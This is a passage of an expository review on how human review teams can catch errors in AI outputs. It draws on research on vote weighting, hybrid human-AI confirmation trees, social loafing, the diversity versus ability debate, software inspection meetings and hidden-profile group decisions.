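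One remedy is to give better reviewers more votes. *Making better decisions in groups* (2017), a review of research on group decisions, often recommends this. In the example above, giving the 90% reviewer more votes than the other two together would restore the team to 90%. To identify that reviewer, the organisation has to test its reviewers on outputs with known answers. When it doesn't know who is better, Kurvers and colleagues recommend pooling, because the group will at least beat its average member.

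A reviewer's confidence is not a reliable substitute for a test. The 2016 study also tried adopting the most confident doctor's diagnosis, which again worked only among doctors of similar accuracy. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had never met and took the more confident person's answer on each question. The pairs usually did better than their better member, but they did worse on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat's explanation is that confidence reflects how widely others share an answer rather than whether it is correct. Following the most confident reviewer therefore does not protect a team from outputs that mislead most reviewers, which are the ones it most needs to catch.

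Teams can also combine open-ended verdicts, such as diagnoses. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (2023) describes a method that matches different people's names for the same disease and scores each disease by its place on each person's ranked list. One of its scoring rules gives 1 point for a first choice, half a point for a second and a third of a point for a third. On 1,333 cases, pooling ten people's diagnoses raised accuracy from 46% to 76%, according to the Max Planck Society's *Collective intelligence makes fewer diagnostic errors*.

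*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of nonspecialists outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. It doesn't show whether equally large groups of specialists would have done better still.

### Keeping the AI's verdict separate

An AI system can cast one of the votes, provided that it and the people judge the case without seeing each other's answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a simple way to do this:

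1. One person and the AI each judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their shared verdict stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen either answer, decides.

If people are right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent, the chance of a correct verdict is:

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second person sides with the correct answer. The table applies the formula to people who are right 70% of the time. A majority vote of three such people is right 78.4% of the time.

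| AI alone | Hybrid confirmation tree | People needed per case, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% | 1.46 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 1.42 |
| 80% | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| 90% | 86.8% | 1.34 |

A three-person vote uses an average of 2.42 people per case, even if the third votes only when the first two disagree. The tree therefore saves about one person per case. It beats both the AI alone and the human vote only when the AI is somewhat better than the people. When the AI is much better, the people overrule it too often.

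Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing sets of human and AI judgments, two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether offenders would be rearrested. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a three-person vote, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat votes among 15 people, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in every set, so much of its advantage came from including the AI's more accurate judgments. The reason to use the tree instead of the AI alone is accountability, since at least one person approves every verdict.

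In five of the six datasets, people shared more errors with each other than with the AI, as measured by how closely their verdicts agreed after correcting for chance. But when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody looks at the case again. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, this happens in 6% of cases when their errors are independent, and in more when the errors are correlated.

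More commonly, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with the tree, which it describes as independent aggregation, on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgments. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference arose in the one-third of cases where the first human verdict and the AI's disagreed.

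| How often the final verdict was correct after a disagreement | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person saw the AI's answer and could switch | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decided without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their own view, which hurt them when the AI was right and helped them when it was wrong. The tiebreakers did the opposite. Over all cases, the tree did 10.4 points better than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those differences held, its advantage would disappear if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

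The right-hand column of the table matters more for a team whose job is to catch a model's errors, and independent aggregation did worse there. The arrangement with the higher overall accuracy can therefore have the lower detection rate. The tiebreakers' 47% also suggests that cases that mislead an AI tend to be hard for people too, so the second person often repeats the AI's mistake.

The two approaches also used different numbers of people. Depending on the dataset, the tree called in a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while each advised person worked alone. The gain depended heavily on the second person's skill. In the five datasets where the researchers could rank the same people with and without advice, weak performers gained 17 points over AI advice when a strong performer broke the ties, but lost 1 point when another weak performer did. Since ties arise in a minority of cases,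 *Beyond AI advice* recommends keeping the scarcest experts to break them.

Both studies used questions that had two possible answers and that a person could answer without the AI. A reviewer checking a model's long report could not easily write a second report and see whether the two agree. The rule is better suited to individual yes-or-no decisions within the review, such as whether a cited case supports a claim.

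### Less careful checking when someone else also checks

The calculations so far assume that people check as carefully in a team as they would alone. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes several experiments that found this. In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, people who reviewed a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this did not happen when the colleague was less reliable. In a 2018 experiment, pairs verified automated decisions in a simulated chemical plant, and each person checked so much less that the pair together verified no more than one person working alone.

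Loafing seems to depend on what the second inspector can see. Cymek asked people to search blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among similar Fs. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, and neither put in less effort than people working alone. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms over 320 images, 3.0 compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors.

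In the second experiment, Cymek scripted the marks that second inspectors believed came from a partner. The scripted partner found every target in the first three-quarters of the session and none in the rest. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine remaining targets and solo inspectors found 3.2, so seeing the marks did little harm. Pairs again found far more targets than individuals, at 67%.

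In an earlier study by Cymek and Manzey, participants had other tasks to do at the same time. Second checkers put in much less effort when they could see a reliable partner's results, but showed no drop when they could not. Cymek suggests that the extra workload may explain the difference between the two studies. Reviewers with a queue of other work probably resemble the participants in the earlier study more than those who had a single task and an hour to do it.

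Working after a machine can have a similar effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot appeared to have marked the defects. These staged marks correctly identified 91 of the 96 defects and missed five, all in the last quarter of the session. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five and people working after the robot found 3.3, so the number missed roughly doubled, from 0.8 to 1.7.

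The two groups spent about the same time on each board, searched about the same area and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues conclude that people working after the robot probably looked at the defects without paying full attention. A supervisor who monitored only review time would not have noticed this. Practice could also explain the result. By the last quarter, the people working alone had spent three-quarters of the session finding defects themselves, while the others had seen every defect already marked.

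One precaution is to hide the first verdict from the second checker. Cymek cites a study of breast screening in which radiologists who could not see a colleague's reading detected slightly more cancers than those who could, but also raised slightly more false alarms. Another precaution might be to give reviewers different things to look for, since people tend to loaf more when their work duplicates someone else's. A lawyer who knows that nobody else on the team can check the statutes has more reason to stay alert than a third fact-checker does. Cymek's experiments did not test this, because both members of each pair always searched for the same thing.

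## Whether variety can make up for lower skill

Choosing reviewers for variety can mean passing over a stronger candidate. When a team pools its findings, this helps only if the weaker candidate is more likely than the stronger one to catch some of the errors that the rest of the team misses. Hong and Page (2004) went further in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, claiming that a team picked at random can beat a team of the best individuals, which they call "diversity trumps ability". They supported this with a computer simulation and a theorem, neither of which involved real people or AI outputs.

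### Hong and Page's simulation

The task is to find the highest number on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each "solver" is a simple program with its own search rule, a list of three different step lengths. Hong and Page illustrate this on a smaller circle of 200 points, where a solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) starts at point 194:

1. It looks one step ahead, at point 195. If the value there is lower, it stays where it is.
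2. It looks four steps ahead, at point 198. If the value there is higher, it moves.
3. It looks 11 steps ahead of its new position, at point 9, and again moves if the value is higher.
4. It keeps going through its list and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value.

A group works as a relay. The first solver searches until it gets stuck, the second continues from that point, and so on. After the last solver finishes, the first tries again. The search ends only at a point that no member can improve on.

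With steps of up to 12, there are 1,320 possible rules. Hong and Page ranked them by the average value each reached over all starting points. They then compared groups of the top-ranked rules with groups drawn at random and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Group | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps of up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, steps of up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
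| 10 solvers, steps of up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Hong and Page attribute the random group's lead to similarity among high-scoring rules, which makes the best solvers get stuck in the same places. In the first row, the rules of two top scorers differed at 71% of positions on average, compared with 91% for two random solvers. The lead shrank in groups of 20 because a larger group of top scorers contains more varied rules.

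The solvers hardly differed in skill, however. In a typical run the best scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random gave up very little skill. Nielsen's novices and double specialists were much further apart. The pool of solvers also contained no real expert. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), points out that a solver that checked every point would always find the highest one.

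### The theorem and its critics

Hong and Page offered their theorem as the logic behind the simulation. Its main assumptions are:

- no solver ever makes a solution worse;
- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it;
- one solver has a higher average score than all the others.

In the proof, solvers are drawn repeatedly from this pool, with an unlimited supply of copies. A large enough random group will almost certainly include, for any imperfect solution, someone who can improve it, so the group always reaches the best solution. A large enough list of candidates will contain enough copies of the top solver to fill the whole "best" group. Copies get stuck in the same places, so this group does no better than the top solver alone, which sometimes fails.

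Thompson argues that this does little more than restate the assumptions, which already guarantee that the whole pool succeeds and that any one solver sometimes fails. Her example has six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will very probably produce a group that includes all six. If someone throws the die 10,000 times and keeps the 50 best solvers, those 50 will very probably be copies of the same one. Employers cannot hire 50 copies of an applicant, so Thompson concludes that the theorem does not apply to hiring. Hong and Page acknowledge that the identical copies come from their simplified version, and say that in a more general version the best solvers are similar but not necessarily the same.

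Thompson also found an error in the theorem. It can fail when two solutions are equally good, because solvers can then pass the work back and forth without improving it. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) lists ten assumptions behind the Hong-Page theorem and illustrates them with a small example. Four solutions are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Solver 1 can move from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.75 to 1. Solver 2 can only move from 0.5 to 0.75, and solver 3 only from 0.25 to 0.5. If each starting point is equally likely, the teams score as follows:

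| Team | Average value reached |
|---|---|
| Solver 1, alone or with a copy of itself | 0.75 |
| Solver 2 or solver 3 alone | 0.69 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | 0.75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | 0.81 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | 1.00 |

Variety can make up for lower skill, since solvers 2 and 3 are each weaker than solver 1 but together beat two copies of it. It does not always do so. Solvers 2 and 3 are equally good on their own, but only solver 2 helps solver 1, because only solver 2 can improve the second solution, where solver 1 gets stuck. Romaniega concludes that the theorem depends on having somebody more able at the points where others fail, rather than on diversity as such. The same principle applies to pooled lists of errors, where a reviewer helps only by finding errors the others missed.

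Whether choosing solvers by ability beats choosing them at random depends on how many copies of each are available. With unlimited copies, the two best individual solvers are both copies of solver 1, which together score 0.75, while a random pair averages 0.81. With only one of each solver, the best two are solver 1 and either of the others, which average 0.88 together, while a random pair averages 0.85. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem, in which ability beats diversity, from assumptions that rule out copies.

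Defenders have focused on the simulation. Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's result, then built groups to be as diverse as possible by their measure. All did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she attributed the original result to randomness. That measure is crude because it compares rules position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. In a 2019 reply titled "Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability", Singer proposed measuring what share of the possible steps a group's members cover together.

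In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, the philosopher Hein Duijf thinks that Singer, and Kuehn in an earlier reply, adequately answered the randomness objection. That exchange does not affect the criticism of the theorem. Duijf accepts a different objection to the simulation from Holman, Grim and colleagues, who showed that its top scorers do not succeed repeatedly, whereas real experts should. In their own simulations, diversity beat ability when a wide enough range of methods was available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

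For error detection, the most doubtful assumption is that nobody ever makes a solution worse, which rules out false alarms. A real reviewer who doesn't know the subject may "correct" something that was right, and colleagues may not notice. Hong and Page's argument therefore fits best where anyone can confirm an error once somebody points it out, as with a column of figures that doesn't add up. Hong and Page also say that they left out communication, and that people who see a problem very differently may have trouble understanding each other's solutions.

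### Yes-or-no judgments

Many review decisions, such as whether a cited study supports a claim, have only two possible answers. According to Duijf, Weymark proved in 2015 that models like Hong and Page's do not apply to such questions. Duijf built a different simulation for them.

In Duijf's model, each person consults a few sources of evidence, such as documents, arguments or personal experiences. Each source points to the right answer with a certain probability, and the person adopts the answer that most of their sources support. The experts are the people whose sources make them right most often. They tend to rely on the same good sources, so they also tend to make the same mistakes.

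Duijf illustrates this with 18 sources, four of which are better than the rest. Each member of a three-person team consults three sources. The experts use only the best four, so their sources overlap heavily, while the members of the varied team share none. The table shows how often each team's majority vote would be right.

| Reliability of the best four sources | Reliability of the other 14 | Experts | Varied team |
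|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 65% | About 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 97% | 50% to 90%, depending on who uses the good sources |

In both rows, the three experts together are right exactly as often as one of them alone. Because they overlap, they lose their lead over the other sources when those sources are nearly as good, but keep it when those sources are no better than a coin toss.

The main simulation used teams of nine, and each person had five sources out of a total of 13 or 17. Duijf spread the sources' reliability evenly over a range of 20 percentage points and tested different averages. Expert teams did better when the average was 55% or 60%, and varied teams did better when it was 70% or 75%. At 65%, the outcome depended on the number of sources and on how the team shared its evidence.

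Duijf tested three ways for a team to decide: voting on members' opinions, pooling all their evidence, or pooling it and giving extra weight to evidence that several members mentioned. The choice of method almost never changed which team won. With voting, a team of nine experts beat its own best member by at most 1.7 percentage points, because the experts rarely disagreed. Varied teams beat expert teams at voting when their members' average accuracy was less than about eight points below the experts'.

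Duijf concludes that expertise matters more when the question is hard, when some sources are unreliable or when the pool includes novices, and that variety helps mainly once people are already fairly good. A mixed team reviewing AI outputs could therefore do well on routine errors and still do worse than specialists on difficult ones. Duijf's model uses no real data, and it treats all pieces of evidence as equally strong. A real reviewer who finds the document that an AI has misquoted would give it much more weight than a vague recollection.

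Luan and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that diversity matters more than ability when groups estimate a quantity, but that ability matters more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. Checking a model's code or proofs looks more like the second kind of task.

A diverse team can also lack a skill it needs. In *Role of Diversity in Team Performance*, Kiss (2026) simulated managers passing one another tasks that each required several skills. Functional diversity raised or lowered performance depending on the team's make-up and how it communicated. Kiss recommends measuring a team's total expertise alongside its diversity, since the usual diversity scores can miss differences in members' abilities.

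### Evidence from software inspection

The closest evidence from real teams comes from people checking human-written computer code. *What Makes Inspections Work?* (Porter and Votta, 1997) describes an experiment covering 88 inspections over 18 months at the telecommunications company Lucent. Researchers randomly varied the number of reviewers in a team (one, two or four), the number of teams, and whether two teams worked independently or the second received the code after repairs. Overall, these changes made no significant difference to the number of defects found per thousand lines of code. Single reviewers did worse than pairs, but teams of four did no better than pairs.

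Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, then looked for what else could explain why some inspections found many more defects than others. Porter and Votta report that the size of the code, its function and the particular reviewers together explained 50% of the variation, while the structure of the process explained only 3%.

The 50% covers differences in the code as well as the reviewers, and some pieces of code probably had more defects to find. The researchers didn't vary the mix of skills in a team, so the 3% doesn't measure the effect of diversity. Their result does suggest that choosing the right reviewers matters more than rearranging them. Two teams that inspected the same code found few defects in common, so reviewers can cover different errors even when nobody has deliberately mixed their skills.

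Porter and Votta also describe an experiment that varied reviewers' tasks rather than their backgrounds. In 23 teams of three, 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers inspected software requirements. Teams in which each member had a procedure for finding a particular class of defect had a higher detection rate than teams whose members used a general checklist or no set method. Members with a procedure found more of the defects it targeted and no fewer of the others. As with perspective-based reading, part of the gain may come from working more systematically rather than from dividing the task.

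Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues (2000), in *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, identify individual expertise at the task as the main driver of review performance. Their theoretical paper applies research on group performance to software reviews and offers propositions for others to test, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it fits Nielsen's finding that a second strong evaluator added more than a weaker one with the same kind of skill. Sauer and colleagues point to expertise in reading software in particular, which a long career writing it may not provide.

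### Evidence from innovation and other teamwork

Researchers have studied mixed teams far more often in creating things than in checking them. In *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, Boudreau and Kaushik (2024) reported one of the few large experiments that assigned people to teams at random. They formed 218 teams of four adults from fields such as business, computer science, law and health. Each team had three weeks to design a new information technology product, and a panel of executives scored the results.

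Teams with an intermediate level of diversity produced the best designs. The most successful had two members from one relevant field and two from another, for example two engineers and two designers. Having only one person from a given field made no detectable difference. Members from fields less related to the problem, such as law or the humanities, brought no direct benefit.

Team composition explained almost 25% of the variation in the scores. Of that share, diversity itself accounted for only about 6% (roughly 1.5% of the total variation), while subgroups of people who shared a field accounted for 54%. Boudreau and Kaushik interpret this to mean that subgroups helped teams coordinate and build momentum.

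Coordination of this kind matters less for finding errors. A lone lawyer may struggle to shape a product that three engineers are building, but in a nominal team, where members review separately, the lawyer's objection goes straight onto the merged list. The finding about lone members is therefore a poor guide to nominal teams. It may be more relevant to interacting teams, where the lawyer has to persuade the others to accept the objection. The need for relevant knowledge probably applies to both kinds of team.

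The largest body of evidence is about teamwork in general. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (*The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They measured the link between diversity and performance as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear link.

| Kind of diversity | Average correlation with performance | Range expected to contain 80% of true effects |
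|---|---|---|
| Job-related (mostly function and length of service) | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 |
| Cognitive (mostly level and subject of education) | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Demographic (mostly sex and age) | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 |

All three average correlations are positive but tiny. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which is about 0.2% for job-related diversity and 0.02% for demographic diversity. When Wallrich and colleagues used only objective measures of performance, the correlation was 0.025 for both. They found signs that significant negative results for demographic diversity were less likely to be published, so the demographic average may be slightly too high.

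The wide ranges in the last column mean that diversity went with better performance in some settings and worse in others. The average correlation was higher in research and development teams, at 0.058, and job-related and cognitive diversity correlated more positively with performance in complex tasks, but these averages were also below 0.1. Joshi and Roh's *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research* (2009), an earlier meta-analysis of 8,757 teams, also found very small direct effects, which doubled or tripled after the researchers accounted for industry, occupation and team type.

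These averages are weak evidence about error detection. Nearly half of Wallrich and colleagues' results concerned management teams, and the outcomes included company finances and creativity. A firm's profits depend on much besides who sits on its board, so diversity could be weakly linked to profits but strongly linked to error detection in tasks where one member's knowledge decides whether the team catches an error. The studies are also mostly correlational, and better-run organisations may both recruit more widely and perform better. The meta-analysis does undermine the general expectation that making a team more diverse will noticeably improve whatever it does.

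## What discussion adds to separate review

When a team meets after searching separately, its members share and challenge one another's findings and decide what goes into the report. The meeting is worth holding only if the result is better than merging the members' lists.

| Step | What the team can gain | What the team can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private search | Findings that colleagues have not influenced | Effort, if members leave the searching to the meeting |
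| Sharing findings | One member's finding leads another to a related error | Findings that a member forgets or keeps back |
| Challenge | Members expose false alarms | Members talk a colleague out of a real error |
| Decision | One agreed report | Real errors that only a minority recognises |

Software researchers have measured these gains and losses by comparing the errors each member listed alone with those in the team's final report. A "meeting gain" is an error first found during the meeting. A "meeting loss" is an error that a member found alone but the team left out of its report. Reviewers in these studies checked documents and code that other people had written, not AI outputs.

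In the earlier example, Ana and Ben's merged list had 16 of the 20 errors and eight false alarms. Suppose they meet, find one more error, wrongly drop three real ones and correctly drop five false alarms. Their report now lists 14 real errors and three false alarms. The meeting has cut their detection rate from 80% to 70%, but they still find two more errors than Ana did alone, with no more false alarms.

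### Errors first found in the meeting

Early measurements of meeting gains, the defects first found during a meeting, disagreed. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues) describes a 1993 case study by Votta of design inspections at the telecommunications company AT&T, where only about 5% of the defects were meeting gains. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1994) found 33% in the first 17 inspections of a study of program code at the same company. The average was also 33% after more than 100 inspections, although many meetings produced no gains and in some, gains made up 80% of the defects.

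Part of the difference may come from how people prepared. When McCarthy and colleagues reexamined their data, they found that high gains were associated with particular developers. Some developers looked for defects in their private time, while others only got to know the code and left the search for the meeting. For 40% of the inspections, the researchers also had notes on what preceded each gain. Only 30% of those gains followed a visible group discussion, so many may have come from looking at the code a second time. The notes could have missed subtler effects, such as a remark that helped someone find a defect much later.

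To test this explanation, McCarthy and colleagues gave teams the same amount of time and varied how the teams used it. In spring 1995, seven teams of three graduate students inspected two requirements documents, which set out what a program must do. The documents had 42 and 26 known defects. Each inspection had two sessions of up to two and a half hours.

| First session | Second session | Average detection rate |
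|---|---|---|
| Read alone, without recording defects | Meet to search for defects | 19% |
| Search alone | Meet to go through the document | 23% |
| Search alone | Search alone again | 46% |

The teams that never met found about twice as many defects as the others. Defects lost in meetings can't explain this, because teams that searched alone and then met lost only about 5% of what their members had found. But the experiment produced only 13 results, and each team used just two of the three methods, so differences in ability between teams may explain part of the gap.

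*A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of lecture slides on this research, describes a repeat of the experiment with 27 professional developers, in which teams without meetings again found the most defects. The methods produced similar results in the first session and different results in the second. Meetings also didn't help teams find particular kinds of defect. Of the 42 defects in one document, five were found more often by teams that met than by teams that didn't, and only one of those differences was statistically significant. However, the teams without meetings raised the most false alarms.

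### Errors lost in the meeting

A team can end a meeting with fewer real errors on its list than its members had found separately. Halling and Biffl (2002), in *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, compared the merged private lists of 31 teams with the lists those teams agreed on after meeting. The merged lists contained significantly more real defects at every level of severity. Teams that put more effort into their meetings added more real defects to their lists, but on average teams dropped more than they added.

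*An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings*, by Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl, gives figures for paper-based meetings in the same line of research. The average team lost 32.2% of the real defects its members had found and gained 23.2%, a net loss of about 9%. Results varied so much between teams that some probably had a net gain.

Teams tend to lose errors that few members had noticed. In an experiment with more than 100 undergraduates, Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio, in *A controlled experiment to assess the effectiveness of inspection meetings*, found that most of the lost defects were ones that only one member had noticed. Halling and Biffl likewise found that the more inspectors had noticed a defect, the less likely the team was to lose it. Land reports the same pattern in reviews of program code, where teams usually kept defects that two or more members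 had found while working alone.

This is a particular problem for mixed teams, because a specialist is useful mainly for the errors that nobody else finds. The earlier example of a fact-checker (A) and a lawyer (B) shows how much could be lost. Their merged list covers 84% of the errors, but both of them find only 16%, so only one of them finds the other 68%. Two reviewers like A cover 66% and both find 34%, so only one of them finds the other 32%. The table assumes that a meeting keeps every error both members found, adds no new ones, and drops some that only one member found.

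| Share of one-person findings that the meeting drops | Two reviewers like A | A with B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 84% |
| A quarter | 58% | 67% |
| Half | 50% | 50% |

If discussion leads each pair to drop half of the findings made by only one reviewer, the mixed pair loses its entire advantage, and neither pair finds more errors than one reviewer would alone. In practice, a fact-checker might defer to the lawyer on legal points, which would preserve more of the lawyer's findings. A team can also avoid the problem by keeping every finding until someone shows it is wrong.

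### Sorting real errors from false alarms

Meetings are better at removing false alarms than at finding errors. Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, compared reviews with and without meetings in an experiment with 24 groups of three. The reviews with meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, but they produced significantly fewer false alarms, and participants preferred them. Porter and Johnson (1997), in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, used a common framework to reanalyse two meeting experiments that they had run independently, and found many similarities in the results. Land's groups also filtered out false alarms, and they found more real defects than the average individual but no more than merged individual lists.

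The lists that reviewers make separately can need a lot of sorting. In the AT&T code inspections, meetings dropped 31% of the items that reviewers had listed beforehand. Of the items that the teams kept or added, only 25% were real defects. Another 57% led only to changes in readability or coding style, and 18% needed no change.

On this evidence, discussion is useful for checking findings but is a poor way to search for more. A team that wants to catch more errors should spend the time on more separate review. A meeting may help if the team has too many false alarms to handle, though it need not cover every finding.

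### Voting first and discussing only disagreements

Deciding whether each reported item is a real error is a labelling task, and members can do much of it without talking. Grünbacher and colleagues tested a way of doing this with 37 students in seven teams, who had first searched a 47-page requirements document for planted defects:

1. Each member rates every reported item alone, from 1 (not a defect) to 5 (a major defect).
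2. Software shows the items on which the ratings differ widely.
3. The team discusses those items and agrees on a rating for each.

The average team removed 15.5% of its false alarms and lost 2.7% of its real defects. Four of the seven teams lost no real defects, and one team that lost 15.6% accounts for most of the average loss. The paper-based meetings had lost 32.2%, but those teams were also looking for new defects. Their net loss of about 9% is a fairer comparison, though it still involves a separate group of students.

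However, most false alarms remained, and the discussion may have contributed little. Grünbacher and colleagues also tried a rule that drops any item with an average rating below a set threshold. They report that it separated real defects from false alarms about as well as discussion did, and it cut the average effort from 100 minutes to 80. A higher threshold removes more false alarms but also more real defects, so the right setting depends on which mistake does more harm.

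Members also don't have to discuss their findings at the same time. *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Distributed Method for Code Inspection* (Scanniello, 2007) describes a web tool that merges inspectors' lists and highlights conflicts between them. In an experiment with master's students, the inspectors settled most conflicts by exchanging comments in their own time, so they could often skip the live meeting. Reviewers of a model's report could work the same way, rating each flagged claim separately and then discussing only the disputed ones.

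### Why members' knowledge stays unused

Once somebody points out a software defect, colleagues can usually check it for themselves, but other errors are harder to see because the evidence is spread across several people. Suppose a model recommends a drug. The pharmacist knows of a mild interaction, the nurse knows that the patient often skips meals, and the doctor has seen a slightly worrying kidney test result. Each fact looks minor alone, but together they rule the drug out. Psychologists call this kind of task a "hidden profile", in which the facts that everyone knows favour one option but the complete set favours another.

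Stasser and Titus (1985) ran the first such experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose between three invented candidates for student president. Some groups received complete profiles, in which candidate A was clearly the best. In other groups, each member read only part of each profile, but the four members together had all of it. The table shows how one version divided the positive and negative facts. The profiles also included neutral facts.

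| Candidate | Complete profile | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 positive, 4 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative |
| B | 4 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 1 negative |
| C | 4 positive, 4 negative | 1 positive, 1 negative |

Every member read all four of A's weaknesses but only two of A's eight strengths, and each member had a different pair. If all four members had mentioned their pair, the group would have seen that A was best. Of the 18 groups with complete profiles, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In the version shown in the table, discussion raised the share of members who wrongly preferred B from 61% to 75%.

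Stasser and Titus explain this by two tendencies. People mostly mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the formula for a team's coverage gives a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that a fact all four know comes up, compared with 30% for a fact only one member knows.

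Later studies support the idea that unshared facts matter most. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 65 hidden profile studies. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of members' unique information that the group pooled, and 0.25 with the share of the discussion that went to unique information. So mentioning each fact at all seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

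These correlations are much higher than the tiny averages that Wallrich and colleagues found for diversity itself. The comparison is loose because hidden profile tasks are built so that unshared facts decide the answer. Still, the difference fits the view that different knowledge helps a team only when members bring it into the discussion.

Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and others that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly even if members shared every fact, because people judge new information in light of the preference they have already formed.

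### Whether prior disagreement helps

Members who all start with the same wrong answer have little reason to look further, so Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better when some members' facts favoured B and others' favoured C. But 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups in which every member's facts favoured B, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A larger experiment gave a different result. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. Each student saw only some of these facts, which made the best candidate look worse than the others. The students then privately named their favourites, and the researchers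 used these preferences to form groups of three with different patterns of disagreement. Other groups received all the facts instead.

| Members before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All had complete information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

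Disagreement helped even when nobody had the right answer, although the effect was barely statistically significant and about three-quarters of those groups still failed. Having one member who was right helped much more. Groups split two against one did as well as groups in which all three members disagreed.

Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for groups that agreed. They also mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. One group that agreed from the start mentioned no facts, and its members just named their favourite and chose that candidate.

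The experiment differs from reviewing in two ways that limit how far its results apply. Members had to work from memory, whereas reviewers can usually reopen the documents. The researchers also told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best, while a reviewer doesn't know whether an output contains an error. Still, the results suggest that an organisation should look for reviewers who reach different verdicts on their own. If two people from different professions both accept a model's wrong answer, their team has no disagreement to discuss.

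### Real and appointed dissent

When everyone agrees, a manager can ask a person or an AI system to play devil's advocate and argue the other side. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews of earlier research that found that techniques like this improve group decisions. However, the techniques also structure the discussion, so the improvement may not come from the dissent itself.

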